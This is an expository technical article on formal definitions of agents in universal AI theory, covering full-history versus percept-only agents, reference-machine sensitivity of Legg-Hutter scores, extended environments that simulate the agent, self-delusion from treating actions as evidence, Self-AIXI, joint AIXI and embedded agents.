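An agent is a strict local maximum of a score if every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities lowers the score, apart from changes that never affect its behaviour. Alexander and colleagues prove that such an agent must be deterministic in every history it can reach. If an agent randomises between two actions in such a history, making the first action slightly more likely gives one changed agent, and making it slightly less likely gives another. The original agent is an equal mixture of these two, so its score is the average of theirs, and they cannot both score lower than it does.

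This proof also works for percept-only agents, because it changes the agent's answer to only one input. For these agents, an input is a list of percepts, which may correspond to many histories with different actions. In the heads-tails example, a change to the second answer applies after both heads and tails. But a given list of percepts can occur only once in a run, so the probability of every history still changes linearly. The original agent is again an equal mixture of the two changed agents, and this time the mixture is percept-only. Strict local maxima are therefore deterministic under both definitions.

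The definitions can still differ on which deterministic agents are local maxima. Suppose only one environment counts, and it gives a reward of 1 for choosing heads twice, 1/2 for choosing tails twice and 0 otherwise. A percept-only agent that always chooses tails gets 1/2. If it starts choosing heads with probability 0.1 at each step, its expected reward falls to 0.1² + 0.9²/2 = 0.415. Every other small change also lowers its expected reward, so "always tails" is a strict local maximum, even though "always heads" gets twice the reward.

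A full-history agent that starts with tails and always repeats its first choice behaves the same way and also earns 1/2. But if it changes only its first step, starting with heads one time in ten, it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. This small change helps because the agent already plans to repeat heads, though the plan has no effect until it first chooses heads. A full-history agent that would follow heads with tails lacks this advantage and is also a strict local maximum. An engineer who improves agents by small steps may therefore get stuck under one definition but not the other, even if the agents behave identically at the start.

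#### One environment for all

The last theorem mixes environments instead of agents. If the weights add up to 1 and the expected total reward always stays in the range from −1 to 1, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected reward equals its score. This environment behaves as if one of the original environments were picked at random at the start, with probabilities given by the weights. The theorem also holds for percept-only agents, because the construction changes only the environment, which still receives every action.

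This is consistent with Alexander's result that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. The mixed environment may respond differently in each run, so an agent usually can't match another agent's reward just by repeating its actions.

The theorem gives another reason why the best scores are equal. It turns the whole score into one decision problem with known odds, and Isbell's result implies that a player who can count its steps gains nothing by randomising in such a problem.

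### Testing whether two formalisms are equivalent

Choosing between the two definitions of an agent is one of several choices in setting up a formalism. Others are whether the agent or the environment goes first, and whether each may behave randomly. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander and Pedersen, examines whether such choices affect which agents count as more intelligent. The revised version dates from about 2025, and a copy of the paper is in the CIFMA workshop website's folder for that year.

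The first version warns that a translation between formalisms can hide differences between agents. Its example concerns agents that receive a percept before their first action. To use such an agent in a formalism where the agent acts first, one can give it a fake blank percept. Suppose a sabotaged copy of a highly capable agent acts like the original if the first percept is blank and like the original's dual otherwise. After translation, the first percept is always blank, so the two agents become identical. If a ranking places the sabotaged agent below the original, no ranking of the translated agents can agree with it.

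#### Voting by environments

The paper ranks agents by a method that Alexander introduced in 2019. Each environment counts as a voter. If one agent earns more than another in an environment, that environment votes for the first. If both earn the same, it votes for a tie. The method then needs a rule for which groups of environments win, and the rule must meet four conditions:

- The empty group does not win.
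- A winning group still wins if more environments join it.
- For any group, either that group or the group of all other environments wins.
- The environments that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.

The last condition keeps the ranking consistent. If agent 1 does no better than agent 2 in one winning group of environments, and agent 2 does no better than agent 3 in another, then agent 1 does no better than agent 3 in the environments that belong to both groups.

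Mathematicians call a collection of groups that meets these conditions an ultrafilter. One way to meet them is to let the vote of a single environment, called a dictator, always decide. This is the only way if there are finitely many environments. If there are infinitely many, ultrafilters without a dictator also exist, but Alexander notes that nobody can construct an explicit example. The method is therefore useful for proving general results about rankings but not for ranking actual agents.

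A deterministic full-history agent and its percept-only counterpart tie in every environment, so they tie under every ultrafilter. Of the two coin-tossing agents, the one that repeats its toss does better in the matching environment and the one with independent tosses does better in the mismatching environment, so which one ranks higher can depend on the ultrafilter.

#### The test and its results

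In the revised paper, Alexander and Pedersen define a transformation from one formalism to another. It translates agents from the first formalism into the second, and environments from the second back into the first. One translated agent must outperform another in an environment exactly when its original outperforms the other's original in the translated environment. The transformation must also preserve comparisons between the rewards that one agent earns in two environments. Two further conditions exclude translations under which all agents or all environments look the same.

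If a transformation translates agents from one formalism into a second, any ranking by ultrafilter in the second produces one in the first that orders the original agents the same way as their translations. Alexander and Pedersen treat two formalisms as equivalent if transformations exist in both directions.

They apply the test to four formalisms, all with full-history agents and whole-number rewards. The table shows where transformations exist.

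| From | To deterministic agents and environments | To deterministic agents, random environments | To stochastic agents, deterministic environments | To stochastic agents, random environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agents and environments | – | no | yes | no |
| Deterministic agents, random environments | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Stochastic agents, deterministic environments | no | no | – | no |
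| Stochastic agents, random environments | no | no | yes | – |

Five of the twelve transformations exist, and no pair of formalisms has one in each direction. All four are therefore non-equivalent by this test.

The positive results follow from treating a deterministic agent or environment as a stochastic one that always assigns probability 1 to a single output. The negative results use mixtures of two stochastic agents that earn different rewards. There are infinitely many such mixtures, each with a different reward between those two. If the translated agents and environments are deterministic, their total rewards must be whole numbers. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between any two, so the translation cannot preserve the order. This argument depends on whole-number rewards, and Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result holds for fractions.

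Deterministic and stochastic agents have the same best score even though they are not equivalent. The test for equivalence requires a translation that preserves comparisons among all agents, while the best score depends only on the top agents.

#### Applying the test to past actions

Alexander and Pedersen's test can be used to compare full-history with percept-only agents, though they do not make this comparison. For deterministic agents, transformations exist in both directions because each percept-only agent is already a full-history agent, each full-history agent has a percept-only counterpart, and the environments need no translation.

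Stochastic agents also pass the test, although for a less satisfying reason. The translation from percept-only to full-history agents again changes nothing. The translation in the other direction turns each full-history agent into one that keeps the original's first action and then always chooses "up". It turns each environment into one that treats every action after the first as "up", whatever the agent does. The original agent then earns as much in the translated environment as the translated agent earns in the original environment. This preserves all comparisons, and the extra conditions hold because first actions can still lead to different rewards.

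By this test the two definitions are equivalent, but the translation discards almost everything the agents do. The agent that repeats the result of its first coin toss and the agent that tosses independently for each action both become an agent that tosses once and then always goes up. The resulting ranking ties any two agents with the same first-action probabilities.

Deterministic agents would still pass a stricter test that required the environments to stay the same, but stochastic ones would not. For example, the agent that repeats its toss earns 1 both in the matching environment and in an environment that pays 1 whatever the agent does. Its translation must therefore also earn 1 in the matching environment, and a percept-only agent can do this only by always choosing heads or always choosing tails. But such an agent earns 1 in one of A and B and 0 in the other, while the original earns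 equal amounts in both, so no percept-only agent preserves both comparisons. Whether the two definitions count as equivalent therefore depends on whether the test allows changes to the environments.

### How far the reference machine moves scores

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of reference computer can move an agent's Legg-Hutter score almost from one end of the range to the other.

Their method uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. For any computable policy, they construct a reference machine that puts a large weight on such an environment. The policy then scores almost as high as any agent can when measured with that machine. This works even for an agent that does nothing.

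Hutter's AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when it uses the same reference machine as the score. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a different machine. They also give a simpler construction that leaves AIXI unchanged and adjusts the score. The adjusted score puts almost all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The weight can be set, for example, so that AIXI scores at most 0.001 while some other agent scores at least 0.999.

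A machine that enforces a policy need not differ much from an ordinary one, measured by how many extra bits each needs to imitate the other. If the policy has to stay in force as long as its expected future reward is above 0.001, the enforcing machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the enforcing one include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter consider limiting the extra bits in both directions to exclude unnatural machines, but point out that this only shifts the problem to choosing which machine to measure against.

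The choice of reference machine can affect the scores of the two coin-tossing agents just as strongly. If the machine gives the matching environment 99.9% of the weight, the agent that repeats its toss scores at least 0.999 and the one with independent tosses scores about 0.5. If it gives that weight to the mismatching environment instead, the first agent scores at most 0.001 and the second still scores about 0.5. So replacing one agent with the other can raise or lower the score by about one half, depending on the machine.

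The equality of attainable scores, by contrast, holds for every reference machine, because its proof works for any set of weights. Alexander and colleagues suggest that symmetry between rewards and punishments is a desirable property of a reference machine. This symmetry would give both coin-tossing agents a score of 0, but would not determine the scores of agents that respond to rewards.

### When computation has a price

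The Legg-Hutter score depends only on rewards, so recomputing past actions doesn't lower an agent's score. If the score also penalized computing time, the best full-history agent could outscore the best percept-only agent, even if both were deterministic.

Suppose the first percept contains a hard yes-or-no question, and the environment gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct answer over ten steps. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and working out the answer reduces the net reward by 0.02 each time. A full-history agent can solve the question once and then copy its previous action, for a net reward of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A percept-only agent with no other memory has to solve it ten times, for a net reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It can infer from its rewards that its earlier answers were right, but not whether they were "yes" or "no".

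The percept-only agent could instead store its answer, which takes one bit. If the penalty for storing a bit for one step is less than 0.02, it is smaller than the penalty for solving the question again. Whether the full-history agent keeps its advantage then depends on what the score counts as memory. If the score doesn't penalize access to the history, the full-history agent has a record without the penalty that the percept-only agent incurs for storing one. If the score penalizes every stored past action that an agent uses, the two agents can have equal penalties.

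The difference can be much larger over many steps. If each run of the agent's program carries a penalty of one millionth, the total penalty over a thousand steps is about 0.5 for an agent that reruns its program for every past action, and 0.001 for one that has a record of those actions.

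## Environments that can simulate the agent

An ordinary environment responds only to the actions an agent takes. An environment that can also run a copy of the agent on invented histories can base the reward on how the agent would respond to histories it could never reach. Two deterministic full-history agents that act alike in every ordinary environment can therefore earn different rewards in such an environment. This cannot happen with two deterministic percept-only agents, because their behaviour in ordinary environments determines how they would respond to any history.

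### The definition

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, call such environments extended. Their formal version is deterministic. An ordinary environment takes the history and returns the next percept, while an extended environment μ also takes the agent π as an input. A run unfolds like this:

- μ(π, empty history) returns x₁.
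- π(x₁) returns a₁.
- μ(π, x₁a₁) returns x₂.
- π(x₁a₁x₂) returns a₂, and the run continues in this way.

Because μ has the whole function π, it can apply π to any history and base the next reward on the output, without changing the real agent. Rewinding a game and sending the agent down a second path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first path. Lattimore and Hutter's hostile environment also runs an agent's program, but it runs the same program whichever agent is playing.

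Alexander and colleagues extend the Legg-Hutter score by also summing over extended environments, again giving simpler ones more weight. They include only computable environments that keep every computable agent's total reward between −1 and 1. They propose this score as a measure of self-reflection, by which they mean basing one's actions partly on one's own hypothetical behaviour.

### A reward for ignoring rewards

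One of their environments has a single possible observation and starts with a reward of 0. After each action, the environment

1. copies the history and changes every reward in the copy to 0,
2. runs the agent on the copy, and
3. gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the action the agent really took, and −1 if it does not.

An agent that ignores rewards earns 1 on every turn. Alexander and colleagues find this almost paradoxical, because an agent could work out the rule and then say, "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so."

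The altered copy still contains the agent's real actions, which the agent might not have taken if the rewards had really been 0. The copy can therefore be an unreachable history, and a full-history agent may respond to it differently from its percept-only counterpart. For example, the reverser's dual starts with "up" and switches direction whenever the reward rises. Its percept-only counterpart goes up if the reward has risen an even number of times and down otherwise.

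| Turn | Full-history agent: real action, answer on the copy | Reward | Percept-only agent: real action, answer on the copy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up | 1 | up, up | 1 |
| 2 | down, up | −1 | down, up | −1 |
| 3 | down, down | 1 | down, up | −1 |
| 4 | up, down | −1 | down, up | −1 |
| 5 | up, up | 1 | down, up | −1 |

On turn 3, the full-history agent can see from the copy that it has just gone down, and since the copy contains no rise in reward, it goes down again. The percept-only agent finds no rises in the copy, so it always answers "up". In the long run, the full-history agent averages 0 and the percept-only agent averages −1, although the two are indistinguishable in any ordinary environment.

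### The tempting button

In a second environment, a button appears on 25% of turns. When there is a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. When there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment changes the latest observation to "button", runs the agent on the altered history, and gives a reward of −1 if the agent would push and 1 if it would not.

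An agent that would push any button with probability p earns on average

0.25(2p − 1) − 0.75(2p − 1) = 0.5 − p

per turn. Always pushing earns −0.5 and never pushing earns 0.5, even though pushing is the better action every time a button actually appears.

A deterministic full-history agent and its percept-only counterpart act the same way in this environment. The environment changes only the latest observation, so the agent took each action in the altered history in response to the percepts that preceded it. The altered history is therefore reachable, so both agents respond to it in the same way. The same is true of the "Newcomblike" environments that James Bell and colleagues defined in 2021, which Alexander and colleagues describe as varying only the most recent observation. An environment can distinguish the two agents only if it uses a history containing an action that they would not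 have taken.

### After an action the agent never takes

An environment can do this directly. In the two-step example, the actions were "up" and "down" and the percepts were (cold, 0) and (warm, 1). The following environment adapts one from the same paper:

1. Before sending anything, it runs the agent on the history "cold, down, cold".
2. If the answer is "up", the first percept is "warm". Otherwise it is "cold".
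3. Every later percept is "cold".

The total reward is 1 if the agent would go up after "cold, down, cold" and 0 if it would not.

One full-history agent always goes up. Another goes up except after exactly "cold, down, cold", when it goes down. Neither ever starts with "down", so neither can reach that history, and they act identically in every ordinary environment. But in this environment, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. Alexander and colleagues use such a pair to prove that agents with identical ordinary behaviour can have different extended scores, at least if the reference machine puts almost all the weight on an environment like this one.

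Many of the 1,024 two-step agents differ in this way. Grouping the agents by their ordinary behaviour gives 64 groups. In 32 of these, the agents go up after "cold" and so cannot reach "cold, down, cold". Each of these 32 groups has 16 agents, of which eight earn 1 and eight earn 0.

A percept-only agent, as Alexander defined it, cannot receive this query, because its input contains only percepts and "down" is an action. The environment would have to leave out "down" and run the agent on "cold, cold". An ordinary environment could send those percepts, so the answer describes something the agent could do in a run.

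The same goes for every other list of percepts. If two deterministic percept-only agents act alike in all ordinary environments, they must choose the same action for every list, so they are the same function. No extended environment can then give them different rewards, because it receives the same function in both cases.

### Experiments with standard learners

Running a learner on its whole history at every step would take too long, so Alexander and colleagues' software creates an untrained copy of the agent and trains it alongside the real one. In the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, the copy gets the same observations and actions as the agent, but every reward is 0. This shortcut worked for 23 of their original 25 environments. One exception rewards agents for acting as they would if the history ran backwards. Each new turn belongs at the start of the reversed history, so the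 software would have to train a new copy from scratch every time. Alexander and colleagues replaced both exceptions with faster environments.

The copy must also make the same random choices as the agent. Alexander and colleagues therefore modified the learners so that identically trained copies act alike within a run, for instance by having them read from one list of random numbers drawn in advance. Otherwise, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step would match its copy only half the time. Its average reward would then be 0 in the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, even though it ignores them completely.

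In the January 2022 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for 100,000 steps in each of 25 environments, and again in an opposite version with the sign of every reward reversed. They repeated everything with five random seeds. Because of the opposite versions, an agent that ignores its percepts scores 0. Four of the agents were standard learners. The Q-learner keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO train a network to choose actions directly. Another, much cruder agent took the first action that had never led to a punishment after the current observation.

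They also tested a modified version of each agent, which they call its reality check. The modified agent compares every action in its history with what it would have done at that point. If they all match, it acts as the original agent would; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. In a real run the actions always match, so the modification changes only what the agent would do after histories it can't reach.

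| Agent | Tempting button, average reward per turn | All 25 environments, original agent | All 25 environments, with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | −0.449 | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| Crude agent | | 0.757 | 0.715 |

All four learners did badly with the tempting button. By the formula above, an agent that pushed almost every button would earn A2C's result, and one that pushed about three in four would earn PPO's.

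The reality check improved all four learners. The smallest improvement, for A2C, is about three times its standard error. Alexander and colleagues explain the effect using the environment that rewards ignoring rewards. Once rewards have influenced a learner's actions, the altered history contains an action that the learner would not have taken, so the copy keeps repeating its first action. From then on, the environment rewards that action and punishes all others, a pattern that is easy to learn.

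The reality check doesn't help an agent that cannot learn. With a reality check, the reverser's dual would earn −1 on every turn after the first. Its copy would freeze on "up", while the real agent would keep going down because its reward never rises again. The crude agent's score also fell with the check. A percept-only agent cannot perform a reality check, because it has no recorded actions to compare with its program.

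Alexander and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the learners, since they tested each one with only one group of settings. They attribute the crude agent's top score to the simplicity of their environments, so in the later version of the paper they added a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent has two joysticks that move the cart in the same way, and it receives a penalty for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes each, with and without the reality check, and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check improved both learners.

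### Does doing well require self-reflection?

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever its environment's responses depend on. In an extended environment, those responses depend on what the agent would do in other situations, so an agent that does well on average across many such environments should need to consider its own hypothetical behaviour. They compare this to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box, where players who look inside have an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent itself takes the place of the box.

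An agent can sometimes learn which choice pays more without knowing how its environment works. The first version of the paper includes a repeated form of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted a player's choice. The player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a copy of the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Alexander and colleagues report that standard learners with no knowledge of these rules quickly learn to take only the opaque box. The copy has the same training and receives the same observation as the learner, so it makes the same choice. Taking only the opaque box therefore always pays $1 million and taking both always pays $1,000, as in an ordinary bandit problem.

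The tempting button is harder, because on most turns the agent's action does not affect its reward. Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent without introspection has no way to realise what those rewards depend on. But it could still find the better policy by trial and error. For example, an agent could push every button for 1,000 turns, push none for the next 1,000, and then keep the policy that earned more reward. The expected total is −500 for pushing and 500 for not pushing, because the copy follows the same schedule as the agent. This agent needs neither a model of itself nor a record of its actions. The standard learners probably fail because they adjust individual actions according to the rewards that follow, and pushing a button that is really there is always rewarded.

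An agent could do even better by knowing its environment. In the formal definition, a pseudo-random generator fixes in advance which turns have a button. An agent containing the same generator could push only on those turns, refusing every invented button and earning 1 on every turn.

Self-reflection is therefore not necessary in every extended environment. But the argument is about average performance across all of them, which these examples do not settle. Neither do the results from the 25 environments, because the crude agent did best without considering its own hypothetical behaviour.

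It is also unclear whether a higher score means more self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues call the reality check inherently self-reflective because the agent must work out what it would have done earlier. But the reality check helps by making the copy predictable, which would be a disadvantage in an environment that punished freezing. They consider such environments contrived, but accept that whether the reality check raises the extended score depends on the reference machine.

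### What an agent does and how it is written

One could object that extended environments reward an agent for how it is written down rather than for what it does. The two agents in the "cold, down, cold" example differ only in one entry, which neither uses in an ordinary run. An engineer could change the reward by changing that entry, without changing what the agent does in an ordinary run.

The definition of the extended score admits only environments that respond in the same way to every program that computes the same agent function. A program's speed and programming language therefore make no difference.

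The unused entries can also affect what an agent does outside a simulation, such as when it takes over from another controller, or when a motor slips and the history records the actual movement. Running the agent on such a history in advance can show how it would respond. But if an agent chooses all its own actions and nobody simulates it, these entries have no effect, and the objection is correct that they are irrelevant to how well it performs.

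In one environment from the first version, the agent decides when to feed a baby, and a copy of the agent decides when the baby laughs or cries. The agent's reward then depends on what it would do in the baby's place. Alexander and Pedersen propose using such copies to train computer game characters to ignore certain players. The training environment simulates how a character would act if the player were invisible, and penalises the character for acting differently.

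The objection succeeds against some environments in the software. One rewards an agent for acting as a copy of it would with half the learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly new experience changes its behaviour. Suppose two programs compute the same function, both learning at a rate of 0.2, but the second has this number built in and ignores the setting. Halving the setting changes the first program's copy but not the second's, so the second always matches its copy and earns the full reward, while the first can lose some. Another environment rewards quick responses by counting the steps a program takes to choose an action. There, a percept-only agent that reruns its program to recover its past actions could earn less reward than a full-history agent that reads them from a record. Both environments can treat two programs for the same agent differently, so the definition excludes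 them from the extended score.

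## Whether an agent should treat its own past actions as evidence

An agent that picks an action at random learns nothing from the pick itself, only from what happens next. An action is itself evidence about a hidden fact if that fact influenced the choice, or if the two share a cause. A full-history agent therefore needs a correct model of how its actions came about as well as a record of them. With a wrong model, it can do worse than an agent with no record.

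### Settings and data

Suppose θ is a hidden fact, such as which of two boxes holds a prize, a is the agent's action, and o is the observation that follows. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, compare two ways of updating a belief about θ:

- With the action as data, P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).
- With the action as a setting, P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

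The notation do(a) comes from the study of causation and marks an action imposed from outside the model. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability of the action given the hidden fact. A model that uses actions as data predicts them just as it predicts percepts, and any value of θ that made the action likely gains weight. A model that uses actions as settings predicts what follows from each action without modeling why the action was taken.

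### The prize and the frog

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert knew, learns that whoever opens box 1 finds a prize there. This is correct as long as the expert is choosing.

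Now the model has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, say box 1.

| Who opens box 1 | How the model uses the action | Belief that the prize is in box 1 | Predicted chance of the prize | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | As data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model | As data | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The model | As a setting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the model treats its own arbitrary pick as a sign of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The location of the prize influenced the expert's choice but not the model's.

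Deleting the action from the record would not prevent the delusion. The expert always finds the prize, so a model of the percepts alone also predicts the prize with certainty. Deleting the action would also discard useful information. An agent that opens box 1 and finds the frog can infer that the prize is in box 2 if its model uses the action as a setting. An agent that picked at random and recorded only the frog would still assign probability 1/2 to each box.

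A larger example shows how the error builds up. The best of a slot machine's five arms wins with probability 0.75, and the others win with probability 0.25. A fallible expert plays the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays arm 3 first and loses. If it uses the action as a setting, its belief that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it uses the action as data, the belief rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to play an arm when it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely when it is not. If the model keeps using its actions as data, each further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds that arm 3 is best rather than any given other arm.

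Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. The model that used its actions as data settled on arm 1 in one run, but played mostly arm 2 in another and arm 3 in the third. The model that used its actions as settings, which amounts to Thompson sampling, played arm 1 in 14 of 15 rounds when counting the last five of each run. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the first model can get stuck on a worse arm.

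The two methods agree when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. If the model can see through the boxes, its choice doesn't change its belief about what they contain. The right method also depends on the order of events. If somebody places the prize in whichever box the agent has chosen, opening box 1 means that the prize is there. A record of actions and observations alone may not show whether the prize was placed before or after the agent chose.

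Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the right behaviour. The model acts, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what the expert would have done at that point. The less probability the model gave to the expert's action, the larger its penalty. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recorded run, the rest of that run no longer shows what would have happened.

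### AIXI's model of the world

AIXI uses its past actions as settings. Its model is a mixture of environments μ, each of which gives a probability for the next percept x after a history h and an action a:

ξ(x | h a) = Σ w(μ | h) · μ(x | h a), summed over all environments μ in the class

AIXI updates the weights with the formula Leike and colleagues use, in which the probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel. So in the prize example, AIXI's choice of a box would not change its belief about the prize.

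ξ is therefore not a probability distribution over histories. With four possible actions, the percept probabilities add up to 1 after each of them, so the total over all one-step histories is 4. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make this explicit by writing ν(percepts ‖ actions) for the probability of the percepts when the agent takes the given actions. The double bar separates what the model predicts from what it receives as input.

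AIXI also assigns no probabilities to its future actions. It works out those actions by planning, assuming it will take the best available action at every later step.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a second mixture, over policies π:

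ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), summed over all policies π in the class

After each action, a policy that gave the action a high probability gains weight. The mixture agent updates the weights of its members in the same way, but Self-AIXI uses the result to predict its actions, not to choose them. At each step, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of each possible action, assuming it then behaves as ζ predicts, and takes the action with the highest.

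This choice is at least as good, by Self-AIXI's own estimates, as what ζ would have done. The choice then enters the history, so ζ learns to predict the improvement, and Self-AIXI makes its next choice by improving on a better forecast. Prediction thus replaces much of the planning. In an experiment with computable approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

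The main theorem of Catt and colleagues compares the reward that the mixture ξ predicts for Self-AIXI with the highest reward it predicts for any policy. In every environment in the class, the expected gap between the two goes to zero. A further theorem extends the result to rewards in the true environment, provided that ξ also learns to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy.

Catt and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. This is hard to guarantee, because that policy depends on predictions made from the whole class. They leave open which interesting classes satisfy the assumption.

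It also requires the agent to be "sensible off-policy". This condition limits how much larger the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy may be, on average, after the worst possible next action than after the agent's own. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shortfall may be at most about 5% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

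Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent on an island wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 0.4 probability that it will swim after jumping in, jumping appears to be worth 0.4, so the agent stays. It would in fact swim if it jumped, because swimming would then be the better action, but it never jumps and so never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model. AIXI jumps and swims because it assumes that it will act well later.

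The self-model's error concerns a history the agent never reaches. How an ordinary agent would act in an unreachable history does not affect what it actually does. Self-AIXI, however, uses predictions about such histories to choose its actions, so a wrong prediction about a history can keep the agent from reaching it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise warns that Self-AIXI must explore enough to gather the right data about its environment.

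### One model for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, an agent that uses a single model for both. The model is Solomonoff's universal distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. This distribution is a mixture of all the probability models that a program can approximate from below. Joint AIXI plans as AIXI would, using the model to predict percepts after each possible action.

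In this mixture, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter show that the percept predictions can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the model gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed level under 1 again and again, without end, so the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls toward zero. AIXI's model cannot fail in this way. If it gives the copying environment a starting weight of 1/1,000, it gives the run a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the run lasts.

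The failure occurs only if the agent's actions follow a sequence that no program can produce and that is chosen to make the model fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so the usual guarantees do not apply to those actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence.

Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 at every step removes the failure in deterministic environments. Without rescaling, the universal distribution's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. With it, the model learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to environments that behave randomly is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

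### Agents that model themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model for actions and percepts, but chooses a class of hypotheses that can include the agent's own behaviour. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts. An embedded agent updates the weights of the universes after every action and every percept. In the version closest to AIXI, it then plans with the resulting percept predictions.

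The prize example shows how the starting weights affect the result. Each universe pairs a policy of opening one particular box with a location for the prize.

| Starting weights | Opens 1, prize in 1 | Opens 1, prize in 2 | Opens 2, prize in 1 | Opens 2, prize in 2 | Belief in box 1 after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Decoupled | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

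With decoupled weights, the policy carries no information about the environment, so the agent reaches the same belief about the prize whether it treats its action as data or as a setting. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if the starting beliefs about policy and environment are independent and every universe gives every history a positive probability. They measure the coupling in a universe by dividing its weight by the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment, then taking the logarithm. For each of the two possible universes in the coupled row, this is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

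#### Playing against a copy

An agent that meets its own copy can be right to rely on the coupling that misled the imitator. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and its exact copy each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives 2, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives nothing.

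If the agent believes that the copy will cooperate with probability q whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so defecting is always worth 1 more. If the agent believes that the copy will make the same choice it does with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c. Cooperating is better whenever c is above 3/4, which includes the case of an exact copy, where c is 1.

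The two calculations correspond to two schools of decision theory. In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by its effects, and its choice has no effect on the copy's. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by how good the news of it would be, and "I cooperated" is good news because it is evidence that the copy cooperates too. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side because it makes cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which predict each symbol from the ones before it. Neither reason shows that the evidential choice is the rational one. A defender of causal decision theory can accept that the copies will act alike and still hold that each would gain by defecting.

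But both schools can accept that the twin and the prize differ. The agent and its twin run the same program, so their choices have a common cause, while the imitator and the prize have no common cause. An agent that treats its actions as settings is safe in both cases but ignores the link between the twins. An agent that treats them as data captures this link, but it needs a correct account of where its actions come from to avoid delusions.

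#### When the predictions converge

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities if the mixture has a "grain of truth". In the simplest case, this means the actual universe is one of the hypotheses and has positive weight. The imitator in the prize example fails this condition because each of its hypotheses contains an expert who opens the right box, and none contains an agent that guesses. Joint AIXI also fails it, because its own behaviour is too hard for any of its hypotheses to compute.

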